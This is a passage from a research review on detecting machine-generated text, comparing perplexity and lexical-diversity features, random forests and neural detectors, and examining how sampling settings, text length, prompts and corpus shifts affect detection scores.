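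| Random forest on pooled predictability and linguistic features | not tested | 0.825 |

The topic test used the same three kinds of text as the training data, whereas the contest's final test used reviews and news. RoBERTa and the linguistic forest did far worse on the final test, while the predictability network did as well as before.

The forest's score of 0.409 is worse than guessing and not far above the score for giving every text the same label, so the forest probably put most of the reviews and news into one class. Its features may explain why. In an early trial, the most important ones included the number of very common words, the number of words missing from Google Books, and dates. Dates are frequent in legal documents and rare in tweets, so a rule learned from them may not hold for reviews.

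The score is therefore a poor estimate of what style features can do in a matched test, such as Opara's on the same corpus.

### What predictability adds to a forest

The last row of the table is closest to the simple classifiers in this field. Skurla and colleagues replaced the predictability network with the summary statistics of token values described earlier. They combined these 56 numbers with the linguistic features as input to a random forest, which scored 0.825. On the same input, XGBoost scored 0.816 and a small neural network scored 0.813.

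The forest's score doubled, from 0.409 to 0.825, when it received plain summaries of predictability. Eight of the 56 numbers describe word frequency and grammar, but the neural versions gained nothing from those features, so the other 48 probably produced the improvement. The forest still scores about 0.06 below the predictability network. Some of this gap may come from the order of the tokens, which the summaries discard, and some from the linguistic features, which may lower the forest's score. Skurla and colleagues did not train a forest on the 56 numbers alone, which would have separated these two explanations.

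They also replaced the GPT-2 models with four newer scoring models from the Qwen, Llama, XGLM and BLOOM families. The pooled forest's score rose to 0.843 in English and from 0.781 to 0.875 in Spanish, where the original models had been weaker. The comparison slightly favors the newer models because one of them, BLOOM-1.7B, is also among the generators Sarvazyan and colleagues list, so it probably generated about one in six of the machine texts it scored.

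For their main analysis, Skurla and colleagues returned to the forest that receives the neural network's output. They added 26 style features in seven groups, such as lexical diversity, readability and punctuation, and repeated each run with three random seeds. Without the network's output, the new features raised the English score from 0.409 to 0.427, but the higher score varied by 0.028 between seeds, so the gain could be noise. With the network's output, the gain was smaller, from 0.875 to 0.877. Adding the newer scoring models as well raised the score to 0.889.

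Shuffling the network's output among the test texts lowered this last forest's score by 0.299 on average, compared with 0.035 for lexical diversity and 0.016 for the original linguistic features. These averages cover English and Spanish, and both detection and a second task, identifying the generator of a machine text. The results differ considerably between the two tasks.

| Feature group shuffled | English, human or machine | English, which generator | Mean over both languages and tasks |
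|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the predictability network | 0.407 | 0.269 | 0.299 |
| Lexical diversity | 0.005 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Original linguistic features | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.016 |

In English human-or-machine detection, shuffling the network's output lowers the forest's score from 0.889 to about 0.48, no better than guessing. Shuffling lexical diversity has almost no effect. Diversity helps somewhat in telling generators apart, and the SHAP values suggest this is because a high root type-token ratio pushed the forest towards three of the six generators and away from the other three.

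Ablation supports this. Without the network's output, lexical diversity was the most useful to the forest of the seven added groups. Removing it lowered the score for human-or-machine detection by 0.025 in English and 0.067 in Spanish. With the network's output, removing diversity lowered the English score by 0.001 with the newer scoring models and raised it by 0.007 with the GPT-2 models.

However, the comparison between the two groups is uneven. The lexical diversity group consists of six raw numbers, such as the type-token ratio and the share of words used once, while the network's output comes from a detector already trained to tell human text from machine text. A forest that receives a good detector's output as an input will naturally follow it, and the network's probability has a correlation of 0.99 with its SHAP values. The 0.299 therefore measures how good the predictability network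 is. It gives little indication of how perplexity would compare with a diversity measure if both went into the forest as plain numbers. The pooled forest could have tested that, but it has no published ablation.

### 284 features and no scoring model

El Attar and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that vocabulary matters most. They extended MAGE, the benchmark on which Basani and Chen tested DivEye, from 27 generators to 30 by adding two newer Llama models and GLM-5.2. Each machine text continues the first 30 words of a human text. For each document they computed 284 features in eleven groups. The largest group has 77 features and covers psychological properties of words, such as how concrete they are and how early in life people learn them, while the smallest groups have two or three features each. Other groups cover word forms, grammatical relations, emotion, parts of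 speech and text length.

A linear support vector machine trained on these features had a macro F1 of 0.832 and an AUROC of 0.969 on a mixed matched test. Longformer, the fine-tuned neural network, reached 0.907 and 0.985. El Attar and colleagues then removed each group of features in turn and retrained.

| Features | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| All 284 | 0.832 |
| Without lexical richness (3 features) | 0.689 |
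| Without information measures (2) | 0.817 |
| Without parts of speech (18) | 0.821 |
| Without any one of the other eight groups | 0.829–0.833 |
| Lexical richness alone | 0.780 |

Removing three features lowered the score by 14.3 points, while removing any other group lowered it by at most 1.5. The three alone scored nine points higher than the other 281 combined. Ablation normally understates a group's value when other features carry the same information, so a loss this large is strong evidence that the other features could not replace these three. On a separate set of unfamiliar kinds of text and generators, the three alone scored 0.894, better than the full set.

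The effect of removing lexical richness varied widely around the average. When El Attar and colleagues trained and tested on one family of generators at a time, removing it lowered the score by 9.5 points for Google's FLAN-T5 models and 5.7 for the family that includes BLOOM, but raised the score slightly for the OpenAI and GLM families. Among kinds of text, the drop ranged from 12.8 points for answers to questions on Reddit to 0.2 for Wikipedia paragraphs.

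### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compared different features. None of El Attar and colleagues' 284 features uses a language model. Even the two "information" measures, compressibility and Shannon entropy, are computed from the text alone. Their ablation therefore shows that vocabulary beats grammar, emotion and the rest, but it can't rank vocabulary against surprisal. Skurla and colleagues found much the same order among their style features, with lexical diversity first and everything else far behind. The remaining disagreement is over whether diversity still matters once a detector uses surprisal, and only Skurla and colleagues tested that.

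The evidence on MAGE is indirect and rather unfavourable to predictability features. As a baseline, El Attar and colleagues retrained a version of GLTR's logistic regression on token ranks. Its macro F1 was 0.458, partly because of a badly placed cut-off, but its AUROC was also low, at 0.729. DivEye, which uses nine better-chosen surprisal statistics, reached 0.88 on the original mixed MAGE test. Both are below the linguistic features' 0.969, though DivEye was tested on a somewhat different set of texts.

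Predictability does help distinguish machine from human text on MAGE. *MAGE* (2023) reports that machine texts had a clearly lower average perplexity than human ones, and that the human texts a fine-tuned Longformer wrongly flagged were unusually predictable. The difficulty seems to come from mixing kinds of text and generators. GLTR's AUROC in the same paper was 0.94 for one kind of text and one generator, but 0.74 with everything pooled. Human news summaries and very short stories are predictable, so a perplexity that marks machine text in one domain is ordinary for human text in another. AuTexTification, whose six generators all ran at the same settings, is much easier for a predictability detector.

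Text length is the more awkward explanation. AuTexTification's organisers trimmed each pair of continuations to equal length, but the example pairs that El Attar and colleagues print are very unequal in length. In one, the human news article has 978 tokens and a type-token ratio of 0.276, while the continuation by Llama-13B has 160 tokens and a ratio of 0.675. At the two rates of decline used earlier for the corpus averages, the human article cut to 160 tokens would have a ratio of between 0.47 and 0.57, so length would explain half to three-quarters of the gap. In another pair, with 1,191 human tokens and 190 from an OpenAI model, the same estimate gives the human text a ratio of 0.50 to 0.61 against the machine's 0.558, so length could explain the whole gap. El Attar and colleagues chose these pairs to illustrate a contrast, so they may not be typical.

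The definitions of the three richness features don't remove this problem:

- The type-token ratio is the plain one, with no correction for length. El Attar and colleagues left out other richness measures because they regard them as theoretically equivalent, though MATTR and MTLD depend much less on length.
- The "global hapax" feature is the number of words in a text that occur only once in the entire training or test set. A long text would collect more of them. Elsewhere the paper says that most counts were divided by the number of tokens, which would remove that advantage if the rule also covers this feature.
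- Lexical density is the share of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. It should depend little on length.

Length probably explains some of the 14.3 points lost when richness was removed, but these results can't show how much. The feature set also includes direct measures of length, such as the numbers of tokens, characters and sentences. If richness only stood in for length, these should have made up for most of the loss. However, the type-token ratio could give a linear support vector machine a more usable version of length than the token count does. The classifier's score can change only linearly with the token count, and on that scale texts of 50 and 100 tokens are almost identical compared with one of 1,000. At the slower of the two rates, the type-token ratios of these three texts would be about 0.73, 0.60 and 0.31.

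The global hapax feature has a separate weakness. Up to 30 generators continued the same opening, so a topical word that several of them choose appears in several machine texts and no longer counts as unique. The unusual names in a human article have no such duplicates. This should lower the machine texts' counts for a reason unrelated to how generators write, and it wouldn't apply to a batch of student essays. The feature also depends on batch size, because a word that occurs once among 2,000 texts may occur many times among the 343,000 texts in the training set. If a teacher checked a single essay, every word used once in it would count as unique. El Attar and colleagues removed the three features only as a group, so this feature's contribution to the accuracy is unknown.

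Their results do suggest a reason to doubt the other study's low score for style. On the unfamiliar texts, the full set scored 0.811, and removing the four groups that helped least raised that to 0.899, because the classifier had learned rules from the extra features that didn't carry over. The linguistic forest that scored 0.409 on reviews and news had more than 160 features, most of them of the same kinds as the removed groups, such as parts of speech, grammatical relations and named entities. A forest with only the six diversity measures, which Skurla and colleagues didn't train, might have done considerably better there.

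## Controlled experiments: changing the generation settings

Predictability features did well on AuTexTification, where every generator ran at temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.9. Some of that success may come from the settings, because cautious sampling makes any model's text more predictable. Researchers can check this by changing the sampling settings while keeping the generator and prompts the same.

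### One generator, 37 settings

Dubois and colleagues picked 2,000 English human texts at random from RAID, covering eleven kinds of writing. They ran each text's RAID prompt through Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta without chatbot training, under 37 settings. One run used pure sampling. The other 36 tried six values each of temperature, repetition penalty, top-k, top-p and two rarer truncation rules, locally typical sampling and eta sampling. Locally typical sampling keeps the tokens whose surprisal is closest to the entropy at that position. Eta sampling drops every token whose probability is below a floor, which is lower where the entropy is higher. All runs stopped at 512 tokens, so the machine texts were roughly as long as the human ones.

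| Texts | MTLD | Perplexity | Binoculars AUROC | Fast-DetectGPT AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 94.6 | 14.3 | | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 28.2 | 2.6 | 0.993 | 0.947 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 38.5 | 4.1 | 0.992 | 0.942 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 70.2 | 11.1 | 0.945 | 0.873 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 121.4 | 38.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Temperature 1.1 | 684.8 | 612.5 | 0.020 | 0.369 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 7,081 | 7,049 | 0.006 | 0.261 |
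| Temperature 1.3 | 15,265 | 14,476 | 0.002 | 0.167 |

At temperature 0.7, the machine texts are far more predictable and repetitive than the human ones. Perplexity and MTLD both rise with temperature and pass the human level between 0.9 and 1.0. If they change smoothly between the measured points, perplexity crosses at about 0.92 and MTLD at about 0.95. By 1.1, the average perplexity is more than 40 times the human average. The largest MTLD values are many times the length of the texts, which happens when a text hardly repeats a word.

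In theory, human text and purely sampled text should be about equally predictable to a well-trained model, but average perplexity was 14.3 for human text and 38.1 for text sampled at temperature 1. The averages probably exaggerate the gap, because perplexity has no upper limit and a few garbled texts can raise the mean greatly. Top-k sampling gave an average of 16.0 with k = 50 but 9.6 with k = 75, although a larger k should raise perplexity, which makes sense only if a few extreme texts distort the figures. The gap likely has two other causes. Once the program draws a strange word, that word becomes part of the context and makes everything after it harder to predict. Many of the human texts had also been public for years before Meta trained the model, so it may have seen them already.

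The other settings moved the features just as much.

| Texts | MTLD | Perplexity | Binoculars AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 94.6 | 14.3 | |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 51.0 | 5.0 | 0.992 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 81.7 | 11.1 | 0.919 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 102.5 | 73.7 | 0.636 |
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 28.8 | 2.7 | 0.996 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 69.8 | 10.4 | 0.973 |
| Eta sampling, 0.0001 | 93.5 | 17.4 | 0.767 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 428.2 | 107.6 | 0.071 |
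| Repetition penalty 1.2 | 4,374 | 547.1 | 0.016 |

Truncation keeps text predictable and repetitive, though less so as the cut-off loosens. Even a very small repetition penalty has the opposite effect. At 1.05, the mildest penalty Dubois and colleagues tried, MTLD was more than four times the human average.

Much of the text generated at extreme settings is unusable. Dubois and colleagues print several answers to a prompt asking for the abstract of a paper on image segmentation. At temperature 0.5, the model wrote a plausible abstract, then repeated the prompt and the same abstract. With top-p at 0.3, it kept repeating a single sentence. At temperature 1.2, the answer starts as rough English and soon breaks down into scraps of code and unrelated words. Nobody would hand in such text, so very high temperatures matter less in practice than their place in the table suggests. With a repetition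 penalty of 1.05, however, the answer reads like a clumsy but recognizable abstract, apart from an invented word or two, and Binoculars ranked texts from that setting almost entirely the wrong way round.

### What the settings do to detectors

Binoculars had almost ideal conditions in this experiment, since its two scoring models were the generator itself and the chatbot version of the same model. Even so, its AUROC fell from 0.99 at temperature 0.7 to 0.02 at 1.1. The two groups are still easy to tell apart at 1.1, but the ranking is almost completely reversed because the machine texts are now the more surprising ones. Fast-DetectGPT had a worse problem with a repetition penalty of 1.05. Its AUROC was 0.44, and its scores for human and machine texts overlapped almost completely, so reversing the ranking would recover very little.

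Dubois and colleagues tried to fix both scores by replacing the main scoring model with an average of the distributions that their generation settings produce. This helped slightly for most settings but hardly at all for the problematic ones, such as temperature 1.1, where the AUROC of Binoculars rose from 0.020 to 0.034.

They also looked for measurements that predict where the scores fail. Binoculars does worse on generation settings whose texts have higher average perplexity. The rank correlation between perplexity and the AUROC of Binoculars is −0.94, close to the −0.98 for entropy. They concluded that perplexity is a poor predictor because its linear correlation with the AUROC is only −0.46. That seems wrong, because the linear correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and no straight line fits perplexities that run from 3 to 14,000.

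Dubois and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa on texts from one setting at a time and tested it on the others. Half of the test texts were human, so random guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

| Training texts | Accuracy, temperature below 1 | Accuracy, temperature 1 | Accuracy, temperature above 1 | Accuracy, repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature below 1 | 95% | 79% | 63% | 68% |
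| Temperature 1 | 88% | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| Temperature above 1 | 52% | 61% | 95% | 88% |
| Mixture of all settings | 96% | 95% | 98% | 98% |

The human test texts were the same throughout, so the 63 percent accuracy can be used to estimate how much machine text the network missed. A network that is right 95 percent of the time on a balanced test must correctly classify at least 90 percent of the human texts. If it classifies the same ones correctly in the next test, an accuracy of 63 percent means that it caught only 26 to 36 percent of the high-temperature texts. Training only on high temperatures was worse still, probably because the network learned to detect nonsense, which the low-temperature texts lacked.

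Training on a mixture of all settings nearly solved the problem, with an accuracy of at least 95 percent on every setting. But average accuracy fell to 72 percent when Dubois and colleagues replaced the human news articles in the test, which came from the BBC, with articles from another news collection. The machine texts hadn't changed, so the additional errors must be human articles that the network labeled as machine text. A detector that handles every setting of a generator can therefore still depend heavily on where its human examples came from.

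The experiment did not include a random forest or any other simple classifier, so any conclusion about them is an inference. A random forest can set two thresholds on the same feature, so one trained on machine text from both sides of the human range should recognize both the repetitive text of low temperatures and the erratic text of high ones. Dubois and colleagues similarly say that a second threshold, for high scores, would fix Binoculars in cases like the mild repetition penalty.

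Two thresholds would do little to detect machine text whose features are close to the human averages. With eta sampling at 0.0001, MTLD was 93.5 and perplexity 17.4, and the AUROC of Binoculars was only 0.77. RoBERTa trained on text from a mixture of settings was still at least 95 percent accurate here, so the text contains clues that averages of predictability and diversity don't capture. A forest on those two features would probably perform worst in this range, where the generator also writes its most natural prose.

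### A random forest on two features

Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, tested simple classifiers directly, on a larger scale but over a narrower range of settings. They took 5,261 human passages of fiction, Wikipedia articles and news, and had six open models continue each one under 59 settings, producing about 1.86 million machine texts. The models were GPT2-XL and five newer ones of 7 to 11 billion parameters, all now well behind the best. The settings covered five methods of choosing words, which were top-k, top-p, temperature, beam search and contrastive search. Beam search keeps several candidate texts at once and extends the most probable ones. Contrastive search picks from the top few tokens but penalizes those that are too similar to the earlier text.

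Each classifier received only two numbers. Predictability was the average log-probability of the tokens under OPT-2.7B, an older open model from Meta, with the prompt included as context. Diversity was a product of three ratios, the shares of distinct two-word, three-word and four-word sequences:

diversity = 100 × (distinct pairs / all pairs) × (distinct triples / all triples) × (distinct fours / all fours)

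This score measures how often phrases repeat, not how varied the vocabulary is. With each word counted as one token, "I saw a man with a saw" scores the full 100 because no pair of adjacent words occurs twice, although its type-token ratio is 0.71. Human texts scored 94.1 on average, and their average log-probability of −2.73 corresponds to a perplexity of about 15.

Garcés Arias and colleagues trained a separate classifier for every combination of generator, kind of text and generation setting, 1,062 in all. A random forest of 500 trees averaged an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.972 for naive Bayes and 0.968 for logistic regression. The forest's average varied with the method of choosing words.

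| Method | Random forest AUROC | Logistic regression AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Contrastive search | 0.981 | 0.970 |
| Temperature | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Top-p | 0.956 | 0.958 |
| Top-k | 0.948 | 0.951 |

Looser truncation made texts harder to detect, as it did for Binoculars. The forest's AUROC fell from 0.988 to 0.924 as k rose from 1 to 15, and from 0.978 to 0.935 as p rose from 0.6 to 0.95. These losses are modest, but each forest was trained on texts from the same setting it was tested on, and that match isn't guaranteed in practice. Garcés Arias and colleagues also trained one forest per generator on texts pooled from 53 of the settings, leaving out the temperature runs. The average AUROC was 0.950, so not knowing the setting seems to lower AUROC by about 0.02.

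The experiment provides little evidence about the region where the features reverse, since the temperatures stop at 1.0. The generation software also applied its default settings along with the chosen ones, and these defaults can include truncation. The machine texts therefore probably stayed mostly on the predictable side of human writing, where one cut per feature is enough. This would explain why logistic regression did as well as the forest almost everywhere. The exception is contrastive search, where the forest led by 0.011. Contrastive search can produce both garbled and repetitive text, so a second cut should help.

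To explain the effect of truncation, Garcés Arias and colleagues ran five models over the human texts and measured how often truncation would have excluded the writer's actual token. Top-k sampling with k = 10 excludes 18.1 percent of human tokens, k = 50 excludes 8.1 percent, and top-p at 0.9 excludes 8.0 percent. A human passage of 256 tokens would contain about 21 tokens that a generator limited to its top 50 could not have produced. Part-of-speech tagging of GPT-2's results showed that most of the excluded tokens belonged to content words, such as nouns and verbs. At k = 10, truncation excluded 42.4 percent of the tokens in content words, against 12.0 percent of those in function words like "of" and "the".

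If exclusion causes detectability, text should be harder to detect when the generation rule excludes fewer human tokens. Garcés Arias and colleagues tested this with rules that drop only tokens below a minimum probability, and this time they switched off the software's other defaults. For Qwen2-7B, a minimum of 0.0003 lowered the exclusion rate from 9.2 percent under top-p to 4.1 percent, and the forest's AUROC fell by 0.14. For GPT2-XL, the same minimum lowered the exclusion rate from 9.2 to 6.1 percent, but the forest's AUROC rose by 0.01 while that of logistic regression fell by 0.11. Truncation is part of the explanation, but the exclusion rate alone doesn't predict how well a detector will perform.

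Text that is hard to detect isn't necessarily good. One contrastive search setting was the hardest of all to detect, with an AUROC of 0.53, but people rated contrastive search output only 2.30 on average on a scale of 1 to 5, against 3.26 for human writing. Over 300 rated texts, the estimated probability of machine authorship had almost no correlation with quality (0.097).

### Earlier results and hidden defaults

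Work from 2021 and 2023 found some of the same effects in models that are now obsolete. *DetectLLM* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) gave generators such as GPT-J the first 30 tokens of news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories, and compared the continuations with the human originals, using the generator itself as the scoring model. The table gives the average AUROC of four threshold scores. DetectGPT compares a text's probability with that of slightly altered copies.

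| Temperature | Log-probability | Logarithm of rank | Plain rank | DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.987 | 0.993 | 0.779 | 0.861 |
| 0.7 | 0.970 | 0.981 | 0.770 | 0.903 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.923 | 0.758 | 0.903 |
| 1.0 | 0.815 | 0.848 | 0.749 | 0.890 |

Log-probability, which is mean surprisal with the sign changed, loses 17 points between the lowest and highest temperatures, and the logarithm of rank loses 14. Plain rank loses only three, but it is a weak score at every temperature, probably because a few very low-ranked tokens dominate the average. In the human texts that Garcés Arias and colleagues analyzed, the median rank was between 1 and 2, while the mean was between 50 and 155. Taking logarithms shrinks the extreme values, which makes the score both more accurate and more sensitive to temperature. For a classifier built on token ranks, the logarithm or counts of tokens within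 certain ranks are therefore better features than a plain average.

Su and colleagues also tested truncation. Across the four generators in that test, log-probability had an average AUROC of about 0.81 at temperature 1, 0.84 with top-k sampling (k = 40) and 0.89 with top-p sampling (p = 0.96). Top-p text was therefore easier to detect than top-k text, whereas Gallé and colleagues had found the opposite with GPT-2, using k = 10 and p = 0.8.

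Part of the explanation is that the cut-off value matters more than whether the rule is top-k or top-p. On the human texts of Garcés Arias and colleagues, k = 10 excludes somewhat more tokens than p = 0.8 (18.1 against 15.6 percent), which fits the GPT-2 result. The later result doesn't fit, since p = 0.96 excludes far fewer human tokens than k = 40. The software's defaults may account for that. If Su and colleagues left the common default of k = 50 in place, their runs at temperature 1 were already truncated, changing k to 40 made very little difference, and top-p was applied in addition to the k = 50 cut-off.

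A hidden default for top-k may also explain why studies disagree about the temperature at which the ranking reverses. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) tested scores that measure how much token probabilities fluctuate along a text, keeping k at 50 while varying the temperature from 0.6 to 1.4. AUROC fell as the temperature rose, and the ranking could reverse only above 1.2. In Dubois and colleagues' experiment, the Binoculars ranking had reversed completely by 1.1. Their temperature runs evidently had no top-k cutoff, because pure sampling gave very different features from top-k at 50 (an MTLD of 121.4 against 75.7). When only the 50 most probable tokens are available, a high temperature can't bring in extremely unlikely ones, so machine text becomes less predictable than human text only at a higher temperature. A full description of the settings therefore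 includes top-k as well as temperature.

In one detector, higher temperatures improved accuracy. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *LLMDet*, wanted to identify which model wrote a text without running any language model at detection time. They proceeded as follows:

1. They generated thousands of texts with each model and found its most frequent sequences of two, three and four tokens.
2. For each sequence, they gave the model all but the last token and stored its probabilities for the next one in a dictionary.
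3. To check a new text, the program looks up these stored probabilities and computes an approximate perplexity for every model.
4. A boosted-tree classifier uses the resulting list of perplexities to choose between "human" and the names of the models.

Wu and colleagues then generated 16,000 texts with LLaMA-7B at each of four temperatures. Accuracy rose with temperature, from 91.2 percent at 0.1 to 92.1 percent at 0.4, 93.0 percent at 0.7 and 94.4 percent at 1.0. They explain that the dictionary holds probabilities at temperature 1, so text generated at that temperature matches it best. This doesn't contradict the other results, because accuracy here is the share of these machine-generated texts that the classifier assigned to LLaMA instead of to another model or a person. A particular generator is easier to recognize when the text closely follows its own probabilities, whereas machine text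 is easier to distinguish from human text when it is more predictable than anything a person would write.

### Text length

Text length is one of the generation settings. The simplest way to test its effect is to shorten the same texts, as Basani and Chen did with DivEye, which did much worse on very short texts. Length and sampling also interact. Gallé and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Ippolito and colleagues in which a classifier was 70 to 90 percent accurate on 60-token texts, depending on the sampling rule. A detector's accuracy at a given length therefore means little unless the other settings are known, and short texts provide less evidence to make up for an unfavorable setting.

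Changing the sampling rule can also unintentionally change the length of the text. In Dubois and colleagues' experiment, machine texts averaged 358 tokens with top-k at 10 and 474 with a repetition penalty of 1.3, although every run had the same length limit. Human texts averaged 389. These differences matter for any classifier that uses the raw type-token ratio, because that ratio tends to fall as texts get longer.

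Some detectors try to correct for length. Wu and colleagues say that LLMDet does worse on short texts, and they add a term to the logarithm of each candidate's probability that grows as the text gets shorter:

adjusted score = log p + (1/L) × log(1/(c + 1))

L is the length of the text and c is the number of models. The correction as published has no effect, because the term is the same for every candidate and cancels when the last step rescales the scores so that the probabilities add up to 1.

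### Prompt wording

The prompt can change the features even if the sampling rule stays the same. In Mindner and colleagues' comparison, the predictability gap disappeared when ChatGPT rephrased a text instead of writing from a topic. Most benchmarks use a single style of prompt, often a request to continue a human opening, but people usually ask a chatbot a question or give it a task.

El Attar and colleagues ran a small test of this difference with their 284 linguistic features and a linear support vector machine. The texts came from, or imitated, ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users argue against one another's opinions. In one collection, models continued the first 30 words of a human text. In the other, models from the GPT, LLaMA and Mistral families received a prompt for a direct response. Within the direct-response collection, the classifier had an accuracy of 98.8 percent and an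 AUROC of 0.997. El Attar and colleagues then trained it on one collection and tested it on the other, first with all available generators and then with only the OpenAI and LLaMA families, which both collections contain.

| Training texts | Test texts | Generators | Accuracy | Machine texts caught | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct responses | Continuations | All | 78% | 60% | 5% |
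| Direct responses | Continuations | OpenAI and LLaMA | 91% | 79% | 6% |
| Continuations | Direct responses | All | 48% | 26% | 30% |
| Continuations | Direct responses | OpenAI and LLaMA | 85% | 90% | 20% |

(The last column follows from the published accuracies, machine-text recall and numbers of test texts.)

El Attar and colleagues conclude that matching the model families matters a great deal and that the prompt seems to matter less. The large gaps between the "all" rows and the others support the first conclusion. The third row is worse than guessing, even though the training texts included the OpenAI and LLaMA families. The classifier apparently learned rules from the other families in its training set, mostly older models, that don't apply to newer ones. The Mistral family, which was not in the training set, can't be the main cause, because it supplied only a third of the machine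 texts in that test. Even if the classifier missed all of those, it caught no more than 39 percent of the rest. With training texts from only the two shared families, it caught 90 percent.

The second part of the conclusion is less certain. Even with the model families matched, accuracy was 85 to 91 percent, compared with 98.8 percent within one collection, and the classifier trained on continuations flagged one human text in five as machine-generated. Some of that loss probably comes from the prompt. But the two collections also contain different models from the same families and separately gathered human texts, so the test can't show how much. A clean experiment would have one generator answer both kinds of prompt at the same settings. Until someone runs it with a simple classifier, a high score on continuations is weak evidence that a detector will recognize a chatbot's answers to ordinary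 requests.

### Settings on commercial services

Anyone who runs an open model can change all of these settings, but a company that sells access to its model decides which ones customers may change. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5-chat, since replaced by newer models, let users set temperature and top-p but not top-k. The paper's experiments varied all three for Google's Gemini. These controls are in the interfaces for programmers and usually don't appear on a chatbot's web page, so essays and emails written there mostly reflect the company's defaults.

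Results from open models may not carry over to commercial ones. With the temperature lowered to 0.7, plain log-probability reached AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.88 on news text from the open models OPT-2.7B and Gemma-7B, but only 0.67 on stories from GPT-5-chat. With top-p at 0.96, it reached 0.57 on GPT-5-chat, barely better than guessing. The comparison involves more than temperature, because the kinds of text differ and nobody outside OpenAI can use GPT-5-chat itself as the scoring model. Still, a low temperature doesn't guarantee that text from a commercial model will look predictable to a different scoring model.

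Text from commercial models can also be easy to detect at the companies' default settings. Garcés Arias and colleagues got AUROCs above 0.98 with their two features on text from GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, both long superseded.

Penalties on repetition may be the most effective settings programmers can change for evading detection. Dubois and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Fishchuk and Braun varied the settings of OpenAI's interface to see which would get text past the company's own detector, since withdrawn. The frequency and presence penalties, which discourage words already in the text, had the largest effect. This agrees with the results for Llama-3.2-3B, where the smallest repetition penalty was enough to reverse Binoculars while leaving the text readable.

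## Transfer tests and audits: new subjects, new generators and flawed benchmarks

A detector in everyday use has to judge texts whose subject, source and generator may all differ from those in its training data. Researchers imitate this with transfer tests, in which they train a classifier on one collection and test it on another, or leave one generator or kind of writing out of training and test on it. Scores usually fall, sometimes by a lot, but the measured drop depends a good deal on how the researchers built the test.

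### Crossing PAN and COLING

Pudasaini and colleagues tested their PAN-trained classifiers on the more mixed COLING collection, and their COLING-trained classifiers on PAN. The table gives F1 for the machine class. The last row is the F1 of a program that labels every text as machine-generated, calculated from the share of machine texts.

| Classifier | PAN to PAN | PAN to COLING | COLING to COLING | COLING to PAN |
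|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.3 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 78.1 |
| Boosted trees | 96.9 | 67.2 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| Random forest | 95.8 | 74.9 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Logistic regression | 95.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 82.8 |
| Always "machine" | 78 | 77 | 77 | 78 |

The classifiers trained on PAN lost about 20 points when tested on COLING, and boosted trees lost almost 30. The classifiers trained on COLING did about as well on PAN as on COLING, or better. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's variety may make classifiers more robust, or that COLING is harder, so scores on it are low to begin with.

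The last row suggests that a bias toward answering "machine" could explain most of the crossed scores, which are close to what a program would get by giving that answer every time. The COLING forest had flagged 74 percent of the human texts in its own matched test. If it flagged the same share of PAN's human texts and caught machine texts at its usual rate, its F1 on PAN would be about 82. The actual score was 80, so it probably kept its score because it was still flagging most human texts. The PAN classifiers did get worse on COLING, since they had been accurate on PAN, but F1 alone can't show whether they kept any skill there without their false positive rates.

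Pudasaini and colleagues also collected texts from three models released after both training collections were complete. Newer models have since replaced all three. The table gives the share of machine texts missed by the best classifier trained on each collection.

| Generator | Texts | Missed by the PAN support vector machine | Missed by the COLING forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 761 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
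| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,049 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 228 | 0.4% | 18.4% |

In their matched tests, both classifiers had missed about 2 percent. The PAN classifier did better on DeepSeek and Gemini than on the generators it had trained on, so a new generator is not always harder to detect. Each classifier failed badly on one model that the other handled well. Pudasaini and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifiers learned the habits of particular generators. That is plausible, but the two are also different types of classifier, which could explain the difference. The test contained no human text, so a detector that flagged everything would have had a perfect score. The COLING forest's low miss rates are therefore unimpressive, and its 18.4 percent miss rate on Gemini is rather surprising.

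Results were more encouraging on Ghostbuster, a collection that Pudasaini and colleagues kept out of training. The PAN support vector machine had an average F1 of 64.0 and the COLING forest 78.6. Always answering "machine" would score 80 if the test kept the collection's mix of two machine texts to one human text. Combining all four classifiers trained on COLING gave 87.1, and combining the four trained on PAN gave 94.6.

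Combining classifiers rarely gains as much as 30 points. At least one of the other three must have done much better on Ghostbuster than the support vector machine, so a single well-chosen classifier might have done nearly as well as the combination. PAN also covers the same kinds of writing as Ghostbuster, whose generators were GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model. The score of 94.6 shows that style features can work on a new collection when the kind of writing is familiar.

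### Features that change with the corpus

To find out why transfer failed, Pudasaini and colleagues compared SHAP values for classifiers trained on the two collections. Classifiers trained on PAN relied most on the variety of parts of speech, while those trained on COLING relied most on the number of paragraphs and the gzip ratio. They argue that classifiers that had learned general traits of machine writing would use much the same features on any collection, so these must have learned traits specific to the machine texts in their own collection.

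The conclusion may be right, but the published averages raise a doubt about the comparison. The part-of-speech feature is supposed to be an entropy, which measures how evenly a text's words are spread over nouns, verbs and other classes. Its average for human texts is 2.3 in PAN, 12.0 in COLING and 13.1 in Ghostbuster. An entropy of 12 bits would need about 4,000 equally common classes, but the tagging software has a few dozen at most. The larger values look like a count of the different classes in each text.

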